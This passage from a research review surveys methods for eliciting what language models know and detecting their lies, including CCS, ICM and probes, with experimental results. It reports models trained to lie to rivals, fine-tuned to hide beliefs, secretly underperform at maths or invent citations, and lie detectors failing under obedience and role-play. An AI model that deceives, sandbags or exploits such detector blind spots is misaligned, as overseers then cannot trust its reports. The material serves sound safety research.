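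PCA isn't as indifferent to consistency as this comparison suggests, though. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the weighted sums that a direction gives for the two halves of a pair. PCA looks for the direction in which their difference varies most:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the sums lie far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term increases the total when one sum rises as the other falls, which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards. PCA on contrast pairs therefore includes a version of both losses.

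The accuracy of CCS and PCA can also differ widely. Schouten and Bloem repeated their tests with activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. PCA fell to 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe got 92%, 98% and 93%. CCS still found truth in these datasets, although it was only the second most prominent difference between the two halves for cities and Amazon reviews, and the fourth for comparisons.

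This is good evidence for CCS, and it counts against the simplest form of Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion, that the method finds whatever is most prominent. It also limits what we can conclude from testing the penalties separately. That test used activations from the answer, where the top direction already predicted truth well in all five datasets, so the confidence loss could succeed on its own by finding that direction.

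In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested whether CCS finds a unique feature by training probes over 20 rounds, with each new probe's direction required to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Roger concluded that there are many "truth-like" features, and that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 more bits of information, rather than the handful Burns had hoped for.

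Burns replied that perpendicular probes can still give the same answers. If 20 activations all carry the same signal plus a little noise, a probe on any one of them will be accurate, and all 20 probes will sort the questions in nearly the same way. Roger also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to chance, which supports this reading. So the 20 probes show that information about truth is spread over many directions, but they don't show that probes along those directions give conflicting answers about what is true.

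Roger's other results are mixed. One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS had found something the tasks have in common. But untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, which makes 50% a misleading baseline. Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. On new questions, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20, which is worse than always answering 0.4. They often scored both halves of a pair as true or both as false, but still answered correctly because the right half scored higher. Their accuracy on those questions can't have come from being consistent.

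### Ranking the candidates

Schouten and Bloem argue that what matters is *relative* consistency: the two sums should cancel out, but they should also be large enough for the cancellation to mean something. This lets them replace gradual training with an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that takes a matrix and returns a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Let X⁺ be the table of activations for the "Yes" texts, with one row per question, and X⁻ the table for the "No" texts. One version of their method solves

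−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) v = λv

For a direction v of length one, the eigenvalue works out as

λ = −2 Σ s⁺s⁻

where the sum runs over all questions. A pair with sums of 3 and −3 adds 18 to the eigenvalue. A pair with 0.1 and −0.1 is just as consistent but adds only 0.02, and a pair with 3 and 3 subtracts 18. The direction with the largest eigenvalue serves as the probe.

This version still favors high-variance directions. A second version corrects for this by dividing by the variance, and it is about as accurate as the first. Both nearly match CCS on the datasets where CCS is reliable. Where CCS results vary between starting points, the two versions mostly fall between its best and worst runs. Neither version depends on a random starting point.

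The calculation also returns lower-ranked directions, each with an eigenvalue. If a dataset isolates one feature, the first eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it does for Amazon reviews. On datasets where CCS is unreliable, the eigenvalues are closer together, which suggests that the two halves of a pair differ in several ways.

CCS did little better than chance on COPA, a dataset about cause and effect. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values in the top direction and found that it seemed to track sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", "His guests went hungry" lay at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS run.

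Nobody deliberately added sentiment to COPA, so other features can also outrank truth in ordinary data. Schouten and Bloem could see signs of this problem in the eigenvalues without any labels, but they needed the correct answers to learn that the second direction predicted truth. These signs also appear only when there are several separate directions. If truth and common belief give the same answer to most questions in a dataset, a single direction could stand out clearly without showing which of the two it represents.

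## Newer methods and how they fare in 2025 and 2026

If CCS tends to find prominent features, one fix is to remove the distracting ones before training. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the subtraction step. The method averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair and clusters these averages. It then subtracts the mean activation for each ending within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

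With the planted words "Banana" and "Shed", one cluster would ideally hold the banana questions and the other the shed questions. Within the banana cluster, the combination of word and polarity has one value in every "Yes" text and the opposite value in every "No" text, so the subtraction removes it. A pair's average should be about the same whichever half is true, so the clusters don't group questions by their answers, and the subtraction leaves the difference between true and false in place.

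On film reviews with random words added, Laurito and colleagues' method raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. When the prompt contained a character's opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA barely changed. Accuracy still depended on whether the prompt mentioned a careful professor. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

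Cluster normalization also gave no appreciable improvement in a 2026 test on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions. This may be because the professor's number was different for each problem, so the averages may not have formed clear clusters.

### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), the method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* proposes, uses a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. It starts from a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, and looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

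U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I(D) counts the contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers compute the first term by putting the other labelled examples into the prompt and measuring the probability the model gives to the remaining label. This term alone could reward calling every claim true, since each label would then be easy to predict. The second term prevents this by penalising labels that break simple rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

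There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

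CCS splits statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. ICM mostly avoids this problem because it uses the labels "True" and "False", which already have meaning for the model. But properties other than truth can also make labels predictable. If a model could infer from the other examples that "True" marks whatever most people believe, it could also predict each common-belief label from the others.

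The results on standard tasks were much better than those of CCS. Accuracy in per cent:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The labels in the last column are the correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgements for the third. The CCS and ICM figures are not fully comparable, because CCS trains only a small probe while ICM's figures come from fine-tuning the whole model. ICM also reached about 80% at guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, compared with 60% for people.

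The researchers tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They concluded that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't already salient to the model.

### How much of this needs ICM

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). Their simpler method asks the model to label some examples, corrects contradictions, puts the results into the next prompt as worked examples, and repeats. This recovered 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even worked examples with *random* labels recovered 53% to 93%, so a large part of the gain comes from making the task clear to the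 model.

These results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it can already do. They did not test ICM with the larger training sets.

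They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels to compare against wouldn't know when to stop the search.

The TruthfulQA result of 90.9% has a different problem. It is not fully label-free, because the consistency rule used the correct labels to require that all the false answers to a question receive the same label. A model that recognised one of them as false could therefore get the others right without knowing anything about them.

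In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect coherent answers to be accurate. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by the joint probability that a model gives them. They prove that if the model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers, favouring coherent sets maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They assume that a pretrained model is that approximation. This assumption is doubtful on questions that people consistently get wrong, because the model learned from what people wrote.

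### Three less convenient conditions

The tests so far mostly used questions with definite answers and balanced data in which no feature was more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* drops each of these conditions in turn. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also describe the experiments in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

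They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared several kinds of method:

- Prompting, with no worked examples, with randomly labelled ones, or with the model's own earlier answers as examples (bootstrapping).
- CCS and PCA on contrast pairs.
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained with correct labels on simple comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would also work on harder questions.
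- A combined probe, trained on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones.
- Ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA, and their weights depended on agreement with the rest of the ensemble or on performance on the easy questions.

As in the 2022 experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

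The first test gave the model two solutions to a maths problem and asked which was more correct. When the prompt attributed one of the solutions, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that accuracy falls more when the added feature is more prominent. But part of the drop in the professor case could reflect a change in what the model takes to be true, since someone who trusts professors would also become more confident in the professor's answer.

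That excuse is weaker when nobody planted the competing features and the prompt said which one the researchers wanted. In LIAR, a dataset of political statements, factual accuracy and political leaning are uncorrelated. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, but all except the PCA ensembles still agreed more with the leaning labels when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

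**Unbalanced training data.** When every maths solution in the training set was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as we would expect from subtracting the averages. But when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, although subtracting the averages should do the same harm.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to prominent features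 such as length.

These scores may measure more than malware detection. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could distinguish some safe sequences from malicious ones by style.

**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms should be a fundamental liberty. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured this with

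relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G stands for the scores on maths and X for an equal mixture of both kinds of score. Suppose the maths scores are +1 and −1 equally often. If every political claim scores 0, Var(G) is 1 and Var(X) is 0.5, so relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims also score +1 and −1 equally often, Var(X) is 1 and relative confidence is 50%.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS failed by learning to separate maths from politics, which an experimenter might spot by looking at the scores. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its answers were confident and orderly, so they would look like knowledge to someone who shared those views.

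PCA ensembles produced the clearest gain from the new methods on LIAR, but they produced no similar gain on the online comments. Neither ensembles nor combined training worked reliably across the three conditions. The researchers did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, which rules out the full form of ICM. Bootstrapping is a related method that takes less compute. They also left out weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Both Llama models date from 2024, so these failures might be less severe in more capable models.

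### Labels do not remove the ambiguity

The easy-to-hard probe was trained on correct labels but still failed several of these tests, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes had failed on negated statements. A probe trained on labels learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, and several features may separate them equally well.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The truth and the answer that the game prescribes are always opposites on rival trials and always the same on ally trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either.

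Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied on every rival trial tested. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, meaning it ranked the false item above the true one in almost every pair. The same probe would score 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth. A score below chance is therefore not evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

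The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the improvement may not come only from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Training on ally trials doesn't always produce the wrong probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer every time, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. But you can't tell from performance on ally trials which kind of probe you have. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on new ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

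von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this kind of confusion in eight existing probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant says when it has no reason to lie.

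Most probes seemed to do well at first. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the *same* character prompt. In a further test, they told the model to put its answer to a sum in square brackets and supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth prefers the wrong answer. AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, for five of the earlier probes and a new one:

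| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
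| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes fell below chance on the brackets test except one, whose developers had deliberately reversed its direction. The new probe's training data included questions on which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the obedient answer was no longer always the true one. Its perfect score on the brackets test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters.

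Another test addresses the worry that probes pick up the beliefs of simulated characters. The prompt gave the model a character who privately holds a false belief, but didn't tell the model to express that belief. Only the reversed probe fell below chance, and several others scored close to 1. At least in this simple case, obedience misled the probes more than the character's belief did. Other things probably mislead them too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and the brackets test, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

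Role-play leaves open whether the model believes what it says. Cooney and colleagues tried to settle this by fine-tuning 13 models to hide a belief and checking that they held it. Some secretly underperform at maths, for example, and others invent citations. The researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some models on unfamiliar tasks, where those that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of questions.

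They compared four lie detectors, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers (0.5 is chance). When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, detection improved with the model's general capability across 31 models. On the models with hidden beliefs, however, the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning did much worse:

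| Detector | Prompted lies | Hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds the detectors use to separate lies from honest answers. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the hidden beliefs, so its scores contained information that its threshold discarded. The "Did you lie?" probe also did well, at 0.85, on a model that got the same secret about its user's gender from a prompt instead of fine-tuning. Its failure on the fine-tuned models therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning, not the kind of lie.

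The fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82. This figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in that reasoning. They could hardly avoid this, since showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.
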